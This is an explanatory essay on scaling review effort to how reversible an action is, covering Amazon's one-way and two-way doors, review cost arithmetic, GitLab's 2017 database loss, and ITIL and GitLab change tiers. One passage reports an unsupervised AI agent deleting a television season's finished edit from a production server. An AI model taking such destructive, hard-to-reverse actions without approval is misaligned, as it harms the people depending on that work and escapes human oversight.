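# One-way and two-way doors: matching approval effort to whether an action can be undone

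## Why review effort is matched to whether an action can be undone

Many organizations require approval before anyone carries out an action, and many of them set the amount of checking by how hard the action would be to reverse. For example, a designer might want to change the color of a button on a company's website, while an engineer wants to delete the company's only copy of a database. If the new color turns out badly, the designer can restore the old one in a minute, and the company has lost perhaps a few clicks. If the database turns out to have held customer orders, nobody can recover them. Requiring three signatures for the color change would waste everyone's time, but the quick approval from a colleague that is enough for the button is far too little review for deleting the database.

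Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, divided decisions into two-way doors, which people can undo quickly and easily, and one-way doors, which they cannot undo or can undo only with great difficulty. Organizations that act on this difference sort their actions into tiers, and all the actions in a tier get the same kind and amount of review. IT departments, for example, commonly separate standard, normal and emergency changes. The question of how much review an action needs now also comes up with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands or send messages. An agent may propose a plan, which is a sequence of actions it has not yet taken, and somebody has to decide which of those actions need a person's approval.

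### The four parts of reversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests treating reversibility as a continuum, on which the practical question is how much money or effort a reversal would take. In a strict sense nothing is reversible, because time runs in one direction, so the strict sense is useless for sorting actions. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of a person who plays tennis instead of working and loses those working hours for good, and *Irreversibility* (2010) repeats the point for medicine and public health. Four things determine where an organization's action falls on the continuum: whether a technical undo exists, how much money or effort it takes, how long it stays available, and whether the action has already affected other people.

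The technical undo is usually a rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for an exact rollback: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever made the change already has the authority to restore that state without another person stepping in, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An undo command does not guarantee even the first requirement. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented undo for a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a pending merge of two versions, it restored the files without the markers of the pending merge. The loss is small, but it would surprise anyone who expected a full undo.

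An action can be technically reversible but take so much work to undo that the option is nearly worthless. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, relayed a Swedish newspaper's account of an AI agent that had deleted the finished edit of a television season from a production server. The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could recreate the season by editing all of it again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not the AI. Most undos take less work than that, but they still take time. GitLab, which hosts software projects for other developers, allows itself up to eight hours to recover from a full database backup.

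GitLab's handbook also sets a retention level of 14 days for those backups. If someone notices a mistake in the fourth week rather than on the second day, every backup from before it may be gone. Even while a backup exists, restoring it can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a file that received an unwanted edit and then a legitimate edit to another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both edits. A merge that took out only the unwanted edit kept the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file alone. The tests were small and artificial, but the problem is general, because the longer a change stands, the more later work can be lost by undoing it.

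Finally, an action can be hard to undo because it has affected other people. A company can delete a public message, but its readers will still know what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release, and canceling a command does not remove data that someone has already copied. It recommends that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review should come before it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a middle category between full restoration and none, which it calls compensatable actions. For example, a second message can cancel a wrong notification, but the recipients have still read the first one, and some may have acted on it.

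*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory over long periods, distinguishes rolling back an agent's internal records from rolling back outside effects such as a payment or a deletion. It describes rollback in general as the rarest capability in the lifecycle it examines, and rollback of outside effects as even rarer.

### When a review pays for itself

How much review an action deserves is partly a matter of arithmetic. The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and no organization's actual policy. A review pays when

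(chance of a serious error) × (share of errors the review catches) × (loss remaining after the best recovery) > (cost of the review).

Suppose that 2% of proposed changes contain a serious error, that a reviewer catches half of these errors, and that a review costs $200 in staff time. If an error would leave a loss of $5,000, the review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50, which is less than it costs. If the remaining loss would be $500,000, the same review saves an average of $5,000, far more than it costs. The review breaks even at a loss of $20,000.

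The same mistake can cause a small or a large loss, depending on whether it can be undone. Suppose an engineer deletes a database worth $500,000 to the company. If there is a working backup, the company loses $5,000 in staff time and interrupted service; otherwise it loses the full $500,000. The engineer and the reviewer are equally careful in either case, but the backup limits the loss, which is why reversibility matters for review.

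Judges and factory statisticians reached similar rules long ago. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Hand (1947) considered whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sunk with a cargo of flour. The attendant had been away since the previous afternoon. Judge Hand wrote that an owner is liable for skipping a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the injury, L, or B < PL. The case also shows why the chance of recovery matters. Hand saw no reason to think the attendant could have got the mooring lines better secured, but an attendant on board would have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

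The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied the same comparison to parts arriving at a factory. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule that a company should inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Below that threshold, it should inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so the threshold is one error in 2,000. The actual rate is one in 1,000, so the store should check every transaction. Deming's version assumes that inspection catches every defect. It also assumes a stable error rate, so even a company that inspects "none" has to keep sampling enough to know that the rate has not changed. Any tier that lets actions through without review needs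 the same sampling.

Deming's answer is all or nothing because there is only one kind of inspection to buy. With a choice of reviews, tiers appear. Add to the illustration a heavier review that costs $2,000 and catches 90% of serious errors:

| Loss remaining after recovery | Average net gain, $200 review | Average net gain, $2,000 review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$150 | −$1,910 | No review |
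| $100,000 | $800 | −$200 | $200 review |
| $500,000 | $4,800 | $7,000 | $2,000 review |

The heavier review overtakes the lighter one at a remaining loss of $225,000.

Organizations can raise the catch rate in several ways. Separation of duties means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. A two-person rule goes further by preventing anyone from taking the action alone. In an independent check, the second person works out the answer before seeing the first person's, so that they don't simply agree with it. Some IT departments send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team making the change that assesses it and either advises on approval or grants it. All of these methods take time, and the delay should be counted along with the salaries. Each also leaves some misses, which are harmful actions that a human or automated reviewer lets through.

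Teams can also reduce the loss if an action goes wrong. That loss depends on whether the action can be undone and on its blast radius, which is how many people or systems it affects. A staged release limits the blast radius by applying a change to a small group first and widening it only if nothing breaks. For some actions, this is a better use of effort than adding any reviewer. DORA, a research program on software delivery, found in its 2025 report that performance had risen despite more instability. DORA wrote in a later correction that this "suggests a form of risk compensation", in which teams tolerate more breakage when their platform makes recovery fast and easy. This is an interpretation of the pattern rather than a test of it, but it is what the rule would predict.

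An irreversible action with little at stake may need no review. Sunstein's example is pulling a wisdom tooth, which is permanent, yet nobody thinks it deserves special precautions. On this view, irreversibility is an "amplifier" of how serious a harm is, and a small harm may still be small after it is amplified. Similarly, a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in an American court must show a likely harm that is both irreparable and serious. A reversible action may still need review if much is at stake. If a change can take down a payment system for millions of people, an hour's wait for a rollback can do serious harm even if the rollback works perfectly.

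The rule treats the chance of error as known, but often the main problem is that nobody knows it yet. Sunstein retells an argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether authorities should preserve a redwood forest or allow logging. If they cannot yet judge the costs and benefits but expect to know more later, preservation has extra value because they can still allow logging next year, whereas logging cannot be undone. Economists call this option value. It favors two-way doors more than the simple multiplication shows, since a reversible step is also a way to learn. But Sunstein warns that waiting can also cause irreversible losses, so it is not automatically the cautious choice. The third term of the rule also has no agreed figure for losses that people do not value the way they value money, such as a death or the extinction of a species. A dollar threshold is probably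 the wrong tool for those losses.

### The two sorting errors

Everything so far assumes that each action is in the right tier, but people can mistake a one-way door for a two-way door. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes such a case. GitLab ran a main database and a spare that copied it. The copying had broken down, and an engineer tried to restart it by emptying the spare's data directory. That is normally a two-way action, because the spare can copy the data again from the main database. But the engineer was logged in to the main database, and although he or she stopped the command within a second or two, it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. The data could not be restored from the spare because the engineers had wiped it earlier that evening.

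The company then discovered that the backups it was counting on to undo the action did not exist. A daily job was supposed to send a copy to outside storage, but the storage was empty because the job used a version of the backup program too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. The warning emails had bounced. GitLab had not switched on another kind of disk snapshot for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing whether a restore worked. By luck, an engineer had copied the database by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data. Even so, GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

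A reviewer who had read the engineer's plan that night might well have approved it, because the plan was fine. The problems were that the command ran on the wrong machine and that nobody had checked whether the backups worked. To address both, GitLab made it more obvious to engineers which machine they were using, and put most of its effort into recovery instead of forbidding certain commands. Its current disaster recovery policy includes automated tests that restore a random snapshot of stored code to a new disk and check it for recent work. An organization that runs such tests has some reason to call a deletion a two-way door.

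The opposite error is to treat two-way doors as one-way. This rarely causes an incident, so it rarely leads to a postmortem, and the cost is easy to overlook. SPC for Excel reports another of Deming's examples, a television maker that tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each. Only 15 in 100,000 were defective, and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30. Testing would have saved money only if more than one in 100 were defective, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on every set of 60 circuits. In the invented example above, a company that sends 1,000 changes a year through the $200 review, each with $5,000 at stake, spends $200,000 to save an average of $50,000.

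Needless reviews may also make the necessary ones less effective. People who face many similar requests tend to start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. If fatigue cuts the share of errors that the reviewer catches from half to one in ten, the $200 review of a $500,000 risk saves $1,000 on average instead of $5,000. That is still more than the review costs, but four-fifths of its protection is gone, and the approval record would look the same as before.

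## Amazon's one-way and two-way doors

Bezos described one-way and two-way doors in his 2015 letter to shareholders, which Amazon filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2016. Writers often misdate the passage to 1997, as Hamilton does in *A Jeff Bezos Letter From 1997 About 'Reversible Decisions' Sheds Some Light* and Bireke does in *One-way vs Two-way door decisions*. This is probably because Amazon attaches its 1997 letter to each new one, but the 1997 letter doesn't mention doors. Bezos was writing about a problem of large companies, and Amazon had more than 230,000 employees by then, up from 614 at the end of 1997.

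### Type 1 and Type 2 decisions

Bezos calls one-way doors Type 1 decisions and two-way doors Type 2 decisions. Type 1 decisions are consequential and irreversible or nearly so, and people should make them slowly, after wide consultation. He thinks most decisions are Type 2, and that one person with good judgment or a small group should make them quickly.

The letter leaves open who should make Type 1 decisions. In a 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, Bezos said they should go up to the most senior executives, while individuals or very small teams deep in the organization should make most of the others. As Amazon's chief executive, he often acted as "chief slow down officer". When someone brought him a one-way decision, he would think of three more ways to analyze it and ask for those first. His example comes from Blue Origin, his space company, which chose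 liquefied natural gas for its rocket's booster and hydrogen for the upper stage. Engineers could change the fuels later, but it would be a very big setback, so Bezos treats the choice as a one-way door.

His case for making the other decisions quickly depends on an earlier argument in the same letter. He writes that a company offered a 10% chance of winning 100 times its stake should take the bet every time, even though it will lose nine times out of ten. On average the bet pays back ten times the stake. But this works only if the company can lose no more than its stake, which is roughly what a two-way door guarantees. Amazon failed with two ventures, Auctions and zShops, before it launched Marketplace, where outside merchants sell their goods. By 2015 those merchants accounted for close to half of the units sold on Amazon. Bezos does not call the two failures two-way doors, but Amazon could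 hardly have made a third attempt if it had been unable to get out of the first.

He then warns that growing organizations tend to use the heavy process for most decisions, including many Type 2 ones, and so become slow and experiment too little. He does not explain why in this letter, but in the next one he describes managers who stop looking at results and only make sure they followed the process, which gives them a defense when the result is bad. Ethan Evans, who joined Amazon in 2005 according to Agile Academy's *Lessons from Amazon*, attributes it to fear. *Strong opinions, weakly held (a good leadership trait)* (Evans and Yoong, 2025) describes leaders who double-check everything to protect themselves from being wrong. This seems plausible, since a manager may be blamed for approving a bad change, but nobody is blamed for an experiment that never took place.

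In a footnote to the warning, Bezos writes that companies that habitually make the opposite mistake, using the light process for Type 1 decisions, "go extinct before they get large". He concedes that there is "undoubtedly some survivorship bias" here, which is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Anyone who looks for bad habits among large companies will mostly find excessive review, because the reckless companies failed before they became large.

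Bezos gives no data for the footnote, and testing it would require records of why small companies failed. Whether all reckless companies fail also depends on the odds. Suppose a growing company faces 50 one-way decisions, and deciding carelessly carries a 1% chance of ruin each time (both numbers are invented). About 61% of careless companies would survive all 50. If the chance of ruin were 5%, about 8% would. So some reckless companies should get large by luck, and their founders may well mistake the habit for a strength. A company can also become reckless after it has grown. If the footnote is right, too little review is a more dangerous error than too much, because it can end a company rather than just slow it down. A small company would therefore be wrong to read the letter as general advice to hurry.

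### Deciding with 70% of the information

In his 2016 letter, published in 2017, Bezos wrote that people should probably make most decisions with about 70% of the information they wish they had, because waiting for 90% usually means being slow. He doesn't explain where the 70% comes from. It refers to the share of information, not the chance of being right. Nobody can measure what share of the useful information they already have, so the figure works better as a warning against waiting than as a threshold.

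The advice also depends on the kind of door. Suppose that waiting for more information would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 80% to 90% but cost $10,000. If a wrong choice costs $5,000 to reverse, the information is worth 0.1 × $5,000, or $500, and the company should decide now. If a wrong choice costs $500,000, the information is worth $50,000 and the company should wait. Bezos similarly writes that being wrong may cost less than people think if they are good at correcting course. For one-way doors, he gave nearly the opposite advice in the interview, saying that anyone who can think of another way to analyze the decision should slow down and do it.

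Bezos also recommends the phrase "disagree and commit". Amazon Studios wanted to make a show that he doubted would be interesting enough, and he disliked the business terms. The team still wanted to go ahead, so he told them that he disagreed but was committed, and hoped it would become the most watched thing Amazon had ever made. He gave them his objections to consider but didn't veto the show. In the interview, he explained that committing also means not second-guessing the decision afterwards. That can make two-way doors less useful, because somebody has to notice that a decision was bad before anyone can reverse it. A team that commits this way needs to agree beforehand on what result would make it reopen the question.

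Bezos advises teams that want fundamentally different things to take the dispute to their superiors early, because otherwise whoever has more stamina wins. When Amazon decided to let outside merchants compete with it on its own product pages, many employees disagreed. That decision led to hundreds of smaller ones, many of which had to go to the senior team.

### The drift inside Amazon

Amazon developed heavy review processes despite knowing their danger. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, wrote to employees in September 2024 that the company had added many managers and layers during years of fast growth. He complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and of longer lines of managers who each felt they had to review a topic before it moved on. He said the people running projects had become less willing to make recommendations because they expected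 someone else to decide. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon CEO Vows Leaner Teams Amid Bloat, Ends Work From Home* (2024) reported that stories of endless deliberation and layers of approval had become common at Amazon.

Jassy argued that because most of Amazon's decisions are two-way doors, employees should be able to move without all this. He asked each large division to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, and set up a mailbox for complaints about bureaucracy. In his letter on 2024, which Amazon published in April 2025, he reported almost 1,000 emails and more than 375 changes in response. He also repeated that two-way doors are "the vast majority" of decisions, and that the people doing the work should own these decisions and make them locally.

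Jassy gives no count to support "the vast majority", although the claim is easy to believe. A count would not settle how much review a company needs, because some decisions put far more at risk than others. If 990 of 1,000 decisions put $1,000 each at risk and the other ten put $1 million each at risk, those ten account for about 91% of the money at risk.

Jassy's definition also differs slightly from Bezos's. He describes a two-way door as a decision that people can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications", which seems to exclude a reversible decision that does serious harm before anyone reverses it. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes the two kinds of decision differently. In an interview for the podcast Decoder, which Digitpatrox's *Why CEO Matt Garman is willing to bet AWS on AI* reproduces, he objects to the idea that two-way doors are the unimportant decisions.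 He says teams close to a product should make important decisions about it, provided that the company can undo them. He reserves closer inspection for decisions such as a $1 billion investment or a new service that would be painful to withdraw, and he wants even those to go faster and involve more people.

### Who decides which door it is

The interviewer told Garman that every Amazon executive holds on to the idea and that each applies it differently. Garman did not dispute this. Evans and Yoong write that Bezos expected leaders to work out for themselves whether a decision was reversible and, if it was, to act quickly on their best hunch. Their examples of two-way doors are button placements and advertising messages. They count brand names as one-way doors because changing them costs a lot, and price increases because they lose customers' trust. The second example is less obvious, since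 a company can lower the price again the next day, but customers will remember the increase.

None of these accounts describes a formal procedure for labeling a decision or names anyone with the power to overrule a label. Bezos came closest with his role as chief slow down officer, but he could slow down only the decisions that people brought to him. A team that mistook a one-way door for a two-way door would have had no reason to bring him the decision. His advice on escalation would cover an open disagreement about the label, but only if someone outside the team knew about the decision and objected.

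Some decisions are hard to label even for people who know the company well. Lex Fridman suggested to Bezos that creating Prime, Amazon's membership program, was probably a one-way door, though he wasn't sure. Bezos replied that changing course on many decisions like that would be very complicated.

### The New York headquarters

In 2018 Amazon announced that it would put half of its second headquarters in Long Island City, in Queens, New York. In February 2019 it dropped the plan after opposition from politicians including Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Michael Gianaris, who represented the area. Hamilton connected the reversal to Bezos's passage on doors, following a suggestion by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

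Amazon could reverse the plan itself because the campus was still a proposal and the company could stop before moving its staff there. Each later step, such as hiring people in Queens or fitting out offices, would have made leaving more expensive and brought the decision closer to a one-way door.

Amazon could not take back the announcement, and the dispute had already divided the state's politicians. Governor Andrew Cuomo saw the withdrawal as a major loss, while opponents celebrated it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Amazon of leaving because some officials were not flattering it enough. Withdrawing freed Amazon from the project but did not return it to its position before 2018. Supporters had counted on the campus, and New York could not bring the company back on its own. Since Amazon could leave without New York's agreement, the decision was closer to a two-way door for Amazon than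 for New York.

Hamilton doesn't quote anyone at Amazon calling the plan a two-way door, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't show that executives used it. And few companies would let a small team choose the site of a headquarters, even if the choice were easy to cancel.

### Objections to the two categories

Bezos defines Type 1 decisions as both consequential and irreversible and describes the rest as reversible, but some decisions have only one of the two properties. A headquarters plan is consequential but reversible for a while, and throwing away an old draft is irreversible but hardly matters. Garman's answer is to give important but reversible decisions to the teams that know the product, which is reasonable if the harm builds up slowly enough for a team to notice it and reverse the decision. A change that could stop millions of payments within a minute needs more protection,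 such as a staged release, even if a rollback takes only an hour.

Another common objection is that the two categories hide the continuum that Sunstein described. Colin Percival, in the blog post *Thoughts on (Amazonian) Leadership* (2025), agrees that companies can reverse many decisions but points out that doing so is not always free. An entrepreneur who had put off starting a company for years, for fear of being unable to return, gives a good example in Fortune (2017). A friend of his closed a startup after two years and got back into a prestigious consulting firm, but without the promotions he might have had by then. Bezos partly allows for degrees, since he counts a decision that is very expensive to reverse as a one-way door, but he does not say how expensive it has to be.

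Faster Than Normal, a business site, argues that having only two categories forces people to choose, whereas a phrase like "somewhat reversible" lets them put the choice off. It says Bezos intended this but offers no evidence. The argument has some merit, because a rule that people can remember in a meeting may do more good than an accurate scale that nobody uses. But having only two categories can also lose money. With the previous section's invented figures, a company that could choose only between no review and the $2,000 review would skip review for a decision with $100,000 at stake, and so give up the $800 that the $200 review saves on average. A third category is probably worth having wherever such decisions are common.

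The label can also go out of date. In *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, fffej describes a team that chooses a supplier for feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The team records the choice as a two-way door because changing suppliers would take a couple of days. Then the product managers start using the flags to control who gets which features, the data scientists run experiments with them, and another group builds a dashboard that reads them. Replacing the flags in the code is still simple, but it would now break the access controls, the experiments and the dashboard. fffej compares the choice to a financial option whose exercise price rises each time someone builds on it.

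The team can write down what keeps the decision reversible, for instance that no other service may read the flags directly. It can estimate from time to time how much work leaving would take, and test the exit by trying it, much as GitLab now tests its backups. It can also decide that keeping the exit open takes too much work and knowingly accept the one-way door. fffej's claim that leaving can only get harder is too strong. In the letter on 2025, which Amazon published in April 2026, Jassy describes replacing the software that runs AI models inside Bedrock, one of Amazon's cloud services, while customers were using it. He estimates that such a job would normally take 40 people about a year, but six engineers did it in 76 days with an AI coding tool. If AI reduces the work of rebuilding this much, some technical decisions that used to be one-way doors may no longer be, though this doesn't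 help with a leaked document or an angry customer.

The objection with the least satisfactory answer is that the people who want to go ahead are usually the ones who judge whether a decision is reversible, and calling it a two-way door gets them out of a review. In fffej's story, somebody in the meeting remarks that the decision is reversible, and the others talk themselves into agreeing. One possible reply is that a cautious manager can also keep control by calling everything a one-way door, and the drift that Jassy complained about suggests that this was the more common problem at Amazon. But those managers' caution does not stop others from favoring speed.

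Having a second person check only the label is a cheaper safeguard than reviewing every decision. Suppose that one in 100 decisions labeled two-way is really a one-way door with $500,000 at stake, and that two-way decisions get no review. By the earlier figures, the $2,000 review is worth $7,000 on average for such a decision. A check that caught every wrong label would be worth up to $70 per decision checked, enough to pay for a few minutes of a colleague's time. A check that caught half would be worth $35.

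### Evidence that the distinction helps

Neither Amazon's letters nor the commentary on them compares companies that sort decisions this way with companies that do not. SHRM's *Inside Day 1* reports that a "Day 1" culture, Amazon's name for behaving like a young company, is the type of culture that best predicts product innovation and team creativity. But that finding is about a company's whole culture, and sorting decisions is at most a small part of it. Amazon's own growth is also weak evidence, because the company did many other unusual things, and Bezos opens the letter on 2015 by acknowledging that luck plays an outsized role in every endeavor.

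The distinction has spread beyond Amazon. Google's *Performance Tip of the Week #87* (Kennelly, 2024) applies it to making software faster and describes ways to reduce the risk of a reversible change without analyzing it exhaustively. Experienced engineers seem to find the distinction useful, but their adoption of it does not show that it improves their decisions.

Most of what Amazon reports is about speed. Jassy wrote in the letter on 2025 that he was pleased with how much faster the company decided and delivered after it removed layers of management, though he gave no figures. All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026) describes Leo Ohannesian, a product manager who joined a small team building an AI assistant at Amazon. He was used to written proposals, review cycles and funding rounds, and this team had none of them. It moved faster than any team he had worked on,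 and he attributed this to the company fully trusting a few senior people to decide. Faster decisions are an advantage only if they are not much worse. To find out, a company would have to record whether it labeled each decision one-way or two-way when making it, and later compare those labels with the money and effort that reversals actually took. Amazon has since become more cautious in at least one area, bringing back two-person review after its outages of 2025 and 2026.

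## Standard, normal and emergency changes in IT

Amazon expects its leaders to judge which kind of door a decision is. IT departments usually write down their rules for sorting changes, because they make thousands of changes a year to systems that other people depend on, and auditors want to know who approved each one. Many take their categories of change from ITIL, the most widely used guidance on running IT services, which began as a British government project in the 1980s.

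The current edition, ITIL (Version 5), came out in January 2026, according to the training company ILX Group. It still includes managing changes, which ITIL calls "change enablement". ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5)* lists this among the practices that managers can study for a certificate. Global Knowledge's *Announcing ITIL® (Version 5)* (2026) calls the new edition an evolution and "not a reset", so the previous edition's tiers are still a reasonable guide.

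ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* defines three types of change. Standard changes carry little risk, follow a repeatable procedure and are approved in advance. Normal changes need a risk assessment and approval each time. Emergency changes are too urgent for the normal process, for example because a service is down, so they get faster approval and usually a review afterwards.

### One update in three tiers

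Suppose an online shop wants to update its web server software. A small monthly update is probably a standard change. The shop's engineers have installed dozens of these using a written procedure that lists the commands, the tests to run afterwards and the steps for restoring the old version. A manager approved the procedure once, so the engineer only has to record the update and carry it out. The shop can afford to review the procedure thoroughly, because a $2,000 review costs $20 per update if engineers use the procedure 100 times.

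A new major version that reads its configuration files differently would be a normal change, because the old procedure no longer fits. The engineer writes a request that gives the reason, the steps, the test results, the systems that could break and the rollback plan. The request then goes to what ITIL 4 calls the change authority, which assesses the risk and decides. The change authority can be a colleague, a delegated team, an automated check, a change advisory board or, for high-risk changes, business managers. According to ITSM.tools, it is a common misconception that the earlier edition of ITIL required every change to go to the board.

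Now suppose attackers are breaking into other shops tonight through a flaw in the version this shop uses. The engineer on call phones a manager, gets approval within minutes and installs the update. The next day the engineer writes the request that would normally have come first, and a colleague reviews the change. The colleague should also check whether it was really an emergency, since otherwise anyone late with a normal change can use the faster tier.

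Nearly the same engineering work can be a standard, normal or emergency change, depending on how risky and familiar the update is and how long the organization can wait. None of the three definitions covers whether the update can be undone. Deleting the accounts of customers who left two years ago could be a standard change because it is routine and low-risk, even though nobody can restore the accounts. Upgrading to a new major version of a program could be a normal change even if engineers were able to go back to the old one in a minute. Reversibility matters mainly because a rollback plan lowers the risk that the change authority has to assess.

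### GitLab's four levels

GitLab, which deleted its main database in 2017, now publishes detailed rules for changes to the systems behind GitLab.com. Its *Change Management* sorts these changes into four levels, from C1 to C4.

At GitLab, an engineer first checks whether a change needs a request. It does if it carries some risk, involves manual steps, requires a pause in other releases or affects several departments, or if the engineer is unsure whether any of these applies. It does not if merging the code deploys the change automatically and reverting the code undoes it. This rule is the closest GitLab comes to sorting changes by reversibility. Ordinary application releases and most feature flags are also exempt. GitLab says it wants as many changes as possible to avoid traditional approval, mostly through automation.

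| Level | Changes it covers | Example | Approval before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | High risk or high impact, including any downtime for users | Changing how the main databases copy data | A senior engineer or manager from another team, and the engineer on call |
| C2 | Some risk, but no expected downtime for users | A major change to how servers share traffic | The same |
| C3 | Little or no risk, but complex or partly manual | A minor upgrade of a tool | A colleague who reviews the plan |
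| C4 | Very low risk and common, or fully automated | Running existing code that modifies live data | None |

In the C1 example, the change's author first runs the same steps in a test environment, and a database specialist reviews the change. The reviewer from another team follows GitLab's *Platform Leadership Review Guidelines*, under which "revert the change" is too vague for a rollback plan. The plan must be one that an engineer who has never seen the change can carry out, with a realistic estimate of how long the rollback takes and clear signs for when to start it. For planned maintenance, the author gives at least two weeks' notice. On the day, the engineer on call checks that no incident is under way, gives spoken approval and stays until the end. Other releases are on hold during the change.

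None of the listed checks requires the author to rehearse the rollback. This seems a weakness given that GitLab's backups failed in 2017, although its automated restore tests now cover part of the problem.

GitLab also schedules changes for times when people are available to roll them back. Engineers should start a change early enough in their workday to have several hours left for dealing with problems. C1 and C2 changes normally stop on weekends, and all infrastructure changes stop from December 20 to January 5, apart from approved exceptions such as fixes for serious incidents. A change that engineers could reverse in ten minutes on a Tuesday morning might take hours to reverse on a holiday if the person who understands it is unavailable.

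The urgency of a change depends partly on how early somebody notices the problem. In July 2025, GitLab's *Rebuild the zonal GKE cluster gprd-us-east1-c* proposed replacing a production cluster, a group of machines that run the company's services. The cluster was likely to run out of network addresses at busy hours within six months, and engineers could not enlarge the address range without replacing the whole cluster. They had time to plan the rebuild, but might have had to do it as an emergency if they had noticed the problem only when the addresses ran out.

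The C4 example in the table is harder to defend. Running existing code that modifies live data needs no approval, and the engineer decides whether a colleague should watch. By contrast, a script that an engineer runs by hand on a production console is a C2 change. GitLab presumably trusts the existing code because it has already been reviewed, but that review doesn't show that the engineer has chosen the right records. A mistake in customer data can be hard to undo, especially after customers have added to the data.

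### How a change becomes routine

A change qualifies as standard mainly on its track record. GitLab's engineers ask whether anyone has tried it before, how thoroughly they have tested it outside production, and how confident they are in the evidence that it won't cause problems.

A record without incidents is limited evidence that a change is safe. If engineers have made a change 30 times without an incident, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. They would need about 300 runs without an incident to rule out a rate above 1% at the same confidence, and few procedures will have run that often before somebody proposes them for the standard tier. A failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable while the record grows if engineers can undo the change in a minute, but probably not if the change permanently deletes data. Reversible changes should therefore be able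 to qualify for standard status sooner.

GitLab's clearest rule for when a routine change needs more scrutiny concerns feature flags. Its engineers may switch dozens of them in a day, mostly without a change request. But if they had to switch a feature back off because it degraded the service, or if switching it on caused an incident, the next attempt needs a request. The infrastructure team can also ask for one. Sometimes GitLab reclassifies a whole kind of change. *Changes the criticality for scripts being run against production and updates approvals* gave scripts run against production a different criticality level and added approvals.

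Standard status ought to lapse when the software, the machines or the steps change, even if there has been no incident, because a procedure that engineers wrote for one version of a program may be wrong for the next. GitLab has a related precaution for long-running scripts. An engineer may start one as C2 and lower it to C3 while it runs, but ideally only after two people have checked that the code is safe, because releases in the meantime could mean that the script no longer matches the data.

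People can also wrongly call a change minor. In *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, Sheehy and Reed describe a code change with the comment "Minor change, no review needed" that triggered a major outage shortly after its release. They recommend several layers of protection, including staged release, to limit the damage from bugs that both people and automated tests miss.

### Approval during an emergency

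In an emergency, GitLab lets the on-call engineer approve their own configuration change after discussing it with the others on the emergency call. The engineer logs the change after the emergency, and a teammate reviews it then if nobody has already. An urgent patch to the application's code usually still involves two people, because the on-call engineer reviews code that someone else wrote.

Emergency changes skip the earlier review because waiting can cost more than the review saves. Suppose an outage costs a company $10,000 a minute, and a 30-minute review would catch half of the serious errors in a proposed fix. If the fix has a 10% chance of a serious error that would cost $1 million, the review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000, on average. But it adds $300,000 of downtime, so the engineer should go ahead without it. If the error would destroy records worth $10 million, the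 same review saves $500,000 on average, which is more than the downtime costs, so it is worth doing even during the outage.

A later review can reveal a forgotten temporary fix or a workaround that will fail again, but it can't restore deleted records. Reversibility therefore matters more for emergency changes than for standard or normal ones, although it isn't part of ITIL's definition. An on-call engineer who is allowed to restart a server alone should probably still need a second person before deleting anything.

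DORA recommends making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use for emergencies too. Engineers would then follow familiar steps when they are under the most pressure. This works best if the regular process takes minutes, which rules out approval by a board that meets every two weeks.

### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, studied more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that about 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Of the 13,767 incidents, 14% affected customers.

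*Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021) describes "major" changes as high-risk or high-impact. ITIL has no "major" tier, but this description would put most of these changes at the upper end of its normal tier. The firms decided for themselves which changes were major, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*, so the label may not mean the same thing at every firm.

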